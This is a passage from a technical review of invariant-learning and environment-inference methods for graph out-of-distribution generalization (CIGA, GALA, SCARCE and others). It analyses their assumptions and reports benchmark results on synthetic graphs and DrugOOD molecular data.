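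But even the stricter version doesn't rule out the example from Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues state that it does. The spurious feature is the better predictor in both environments under the first explanation (wrong 20% and 10% of the time, against 25% for the other feature) and the worse predictor in both under the second (20% and 30%, against 15%). Both explanations satisfy both assumptions and produce identical data, so a learner would also have to know whether the spurious feature is the better or worse predictor.

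Nobody can check these assumptions on pooled data, since both compare environments that the data don't separate. Chen and colleagues instead argue from chemistry that the way data are collected is unlikely to change whether a functional group or a scaffold is more closely tied to the label. That may well be right for many tasks, but it relies on knowledge about molecules that doesn't come from the training set.

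Lin and colleagues prefer to bring in the outside knowledge explicitly. Their method uses an extra variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time or place of collection, and learns to divide the data into groups using $Z$ alone. It trains a representation $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$ on

$$R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_k\left[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\right],$$

where $R$ is the average loss, $R_k$ is the loss in group $k$, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to that group. The bracket measures how much a group would gain from its own classifier. The grouping tries to make the sum large, and the representation tries to make it small.

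The restriction to $Z$ matters because a grouping that could use the labels might put every molecule whose stable group predicts the wrong label into one environment. The stable group would then seem to be always right in one environment and never right in the other. Grouping by collection date, for example, can't produce this split unless the stable relation itself changed over time. A chemist who has dates or laboratory names for only some of the molecules could still use them to check which part of the molecule stays accurate across dates or laboratories.

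### Why CIGA can choose the spurious part

CIGA, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't invent environments. It selects a part $\hat{G}_c$ of each graph and compares it with parts selected from other graphs, using the contrastive objective

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{e^{\phi(\hat{G}_c,\,\tilde{G}_c)}}{e^{\phi(\hat{G}_c,\,\tilde{G}_c)}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\phi(\hat{G}_c,\,G_c^i)}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the similarity of two representations, $\tilde{G}_c$ comes from another graph with the same label, and the $M$ negatives $G_c^i$ come from graphs with other labels. Training maximises this contrastive term along with the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the selected part. With enough negatives, the term approximates the information that two selected parts share within a class.

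Yao and colleagues point out in their PrunE paper that CIGA and GALA both assume that graphs with the same label have similar stable parts. This assumption fits toxicity a little less well, because molecules can be toxic for different reasons, and harmless ones may have no group in common.

Suppose the assumption holds but the spurious part predicts better, as in the pooled (0.25, 0.15) data. Two toxic molecules have the same version of the group with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, and the same version of the ring with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. For a toxic and a harmless molecule, the probabilities are 0.375 for the group and 0.255 for the ring. Selecting the ring therefore makes positives more alike and negatives less alike, which both improve the objective, and it also gives a lower classification loss.

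A second version, CIGAv2, handles stable parts of unknown size. It also rewards predictive information in the leftover part, provided that part predicts the label no better than the selected one. With these data, correctly selecting the group would violate this condition, because the leftover part would predict the label better.

On Spurious-Motif, the motif alone determines the label, so CIGA's assumption holds and the method does well. When 90% of the training graphs had the base that matched their motif, CIGAv2 reached 63.4% accuracy and ERM reached 49.6%. Correct-n-Contrast, which chooses contrastive pairs but doesn't select a subgraph, reached 50.3%, so the gain seems to depend on selecting a subgraph.

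### GALA's assistant

GALA, the method from the 2023 paper, changes which graphs CIGA compares. It first trains an assistant model with ERM, then chooses pairs by the rule that Correct-n-Contrast uses on images. A positive has the same label as the anchor, but the assistant predicts a different class for it. With two classes, every positive pair contains one graph the assistant classifies correctly and one it misclassifies.

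In the pooled (0.25, 0.15) data, the best predictor uses the ring. The ring always agrees with the label in the 85% of molecules that such an assistant gets right, and never in the other 15%. The group agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sets. Two toxic molecules from opposite sets therefore never have the same ring, but they have the same version of the group with probability 0.625, so the contrastive term now favours the group.

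Few graphs are misclassified when the spurious correlation is strong, so GALA can repeat those graphs in the training set. It also uses only those graphs as anchors, because a batch with few negatives could otherwise pull the representations together and strengthen the spurious correlation.

The argument reverses when the stable piece is the better predictor. In (0.2, 0.4) data, the best assistant predicts from the group. Two toxic molecules from opposite sets then never have the same group, but they have the same ring with probability 0.52, so the contrastive term favours the ring. Chen and colleagues argue that the stable part is still the solution because an assistant trained on such data learns both kinds of feature, but this depends on what the assistant actually learns.

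Their theorem fills the gap by adding a third condition. Within a class, the most predictive spurious parts of the correctly classified graphs must carry no information about those of the misclassified graphs. They describe this as a consequence of variation sufficiency, but it is a requirement on the assistant model, which must make its mistakes where the spurious part changes, not where the stable part happens to be wrong.

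### Results on two-piece graphs

The experiments use three classes, with a house, cycle or crane as the stable piece. The column headings give the strength of each piece's correlation with the label. In the test data, the spurious piece is unrelated to the label. The subgraph selector, trained here with ERM, is the kind of network that GREA, CIGA and GALA build on. The oracle is a reference score for what a model could reach without the shift.

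| Accuracy (%) | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Stable 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33 | 75.65 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| Subgraph selector with ERM | 83.84 | 83.05 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
| GREA | 82.86 | 82.72 | 50.34 | 39.01 |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.51 | 82.67 | 51.76 | 40.07 |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.93 | 49.85 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
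| CIGA | 84.03 | 83.21 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 83.65 | 76.42 | 72.50 |
| Oracle | 84.73 | 85.42 | 84.28 | 78.38 |

When the stable correlation is stronger, GREA, GIL, CIGA and GALA all beat ERM by 5 to 8 points. But the subgraph selector does equally well with ordinary training, so invented environments and contrastive pairs add almost nothing in this case. When the spurious correlation is stronger, every method except GALA falls to between 34% and 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. GALA beats CIGA by 29 points in the last column.

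The pooled data don't identify which piece is stable, so GALA's success on both sides probably depends partly on its validation data, which amount to a second environment with a known label. Chen and colleagues generated these data with a spurious correlation 0.2 weaker than in training (and never below one third). They used validation accuracy to choose the type of assistant, the weight of the contrastive term and the final model. In the 0.8, 0.9 setting the validation correlation is 0.7, so a model loses accuracy there if it relies on the spurious piece but not if it relies on the motif.

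GALA's lead over the other methods is fair because all of them used the same validation data. It shows that contrasting the assistant model's correct predictions with its incorrect ones can turn a hint about the environment into a large gain, but not that the method can find the stable part without one.

A two-class graph version of coloured digits gives a more extreme case. It is the (0.25, 0.15) problem again, with training labels that disagree with the shape in 25% of examples and with the colour in 15%. GALA scored 68.9%, ERM 21.6% and CIGA 15.8%. In this test, the validation data had the same reversed colours as the test data.

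### Drug data

DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting how strongly molecules bind to protein targets. Chen and colleagues used two types of measurement, EC50 and Ki, and held out assays (laboratory tests), scaffolds or molecular sizes for testing. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

| Split | ERM | GREA | CIGA | GALA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, assay | 76.42 | 66.87 | 75.03 | 77.56 | 84.77 |
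| EC50, scaffold | 64.56 | 63.14 | 65.41 | 66.28 | 82.66 |
| EC50, size | 61.61 | 59.20 | 64.10 | 64.25 | 84.53 |
| Ki, assay | 74.61 | 73.17 | 73.95 | 77.92 | 91.08 |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.38 | 67.82 | 71.87 | 73.17 | 88.58 |
| Ki, size | 76.63 | 73.52 | 74.46 | 77.40 | 92.50 |
| Average | 70.5 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 87.4 |

GREA scores below ERM on all six splits, and CIGA scores below it on three. GALA scores above ERM on all six, by 2.2 points on average, though its gains on the EC50 assay and Ki size splits are smaller than the variation between runs. This average gain is much smaller than the gain on the synthetic graphs, and it closes about an eighth of the gap to the oracle. On other molecular splits with unseen scaffolds and sizes, GALA mostly scores below ERM.

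Real environment labels may not help much here either. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graphs via Hierarchical Semantic Environments* (Piao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested invariant learning on a DrugOOD scaffold split with nearly 7,000 training environments. Invariant learning did no better than ERM with the real environments, a random division into two, or an inferred division into two. Using thousands of tiny environments ignores the similarity between many scaffolds, and using only two is too coarse.

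The paper's own method infers environments in several layers, from many small ones to fewer large ones. It uses one contrastive loss to group the presumed spurious parts by inferred environment and another to group the presumed stable parts by label. Its largest improvements over earlier methods were 2.83% on EC50 tasks and 1.29% on IC50 tasks. The method still assumes that the spurious part of a graph can be separated from the stable part before the environments are known.

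### Size, clusters and time

Later methods replace the missing labels with other assumptions. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) assumes that the spurious part is usually the larger one, as a scaffold is usually larger than a functional group. Self-supervised training without class labels then mostly captures the spurious part, and the method uses the learned representation to find the rest. This assumption settles the (0.2, 0.2) example if the ring is larger than the group, but the method would give the wrong answer for a property that depends on the scaffold.

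*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) casts doubt on environment inference in general. It notes that inferred clusters may not match the real environments, and cites work showing that recovering the real ones is infeasible without external information. Its alternative does not divide the data into environments, and relies on the distribution of the stable part varying little.

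In *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) use environments but need no class labels until the final classifier. Their method, SCARCE, takes environments from the dataset or, if the dataset has none, from clusters of a self-supervised representation. The encoder first learns to reconstruct graphs. They chose reconstruction over contrastive learning because a contrastive loss can be low even when the representation lacks the stable features, which no later classifier could recover.

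The encoder is then trained against a network that predicts the environment, much as in DANN, to make all environments look equally likely. This shrinks the directions that reveal the environment without removing them. If a direction shrinks to a fifth of its size, a classifier needs a weight five times as large to use it to the same effect, which makes a squared penalty on that weight 25 times as large. A classifier with no such penalty could scale the direction back up.

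SCARCE had the best score among methods without class labels in 17 of 18 DrugOOD settings, using only clusters as environments. It assumes that the clusters separate the spurious factor. If they separated molecules by the nitro group instead, the method would shrink the feature it should keep. That risk is smaller when the spurious part dominates the graph, so in practice clustering may depend on much the same assumption about size.

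In graphs that change over time, the date of each snapshot can stand in for an environment label. In a network of co-authors, for example, people graduate, change jobs and move between fields. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of how the environment changes from one snapshot to the next. The model generates plausible future environments, and the method varies each node's environment to find patterns that keep predicting the outcome. The method assumes that future environments continue the changes of the past, which a sudden break would violate.

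*Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) makes the related assumption that environments change gradually rather than falling into a few separate groups. Its method infers a continuous distribution of environments from the parts of the graph it classifies as variable, then samples many environments from that distribution. If it misclassifies those parts, it will vary the wrong ones, as DIR does. The dates in the data are real outside information, but they help identify the stable pattern only if the pattern stays constant over time.
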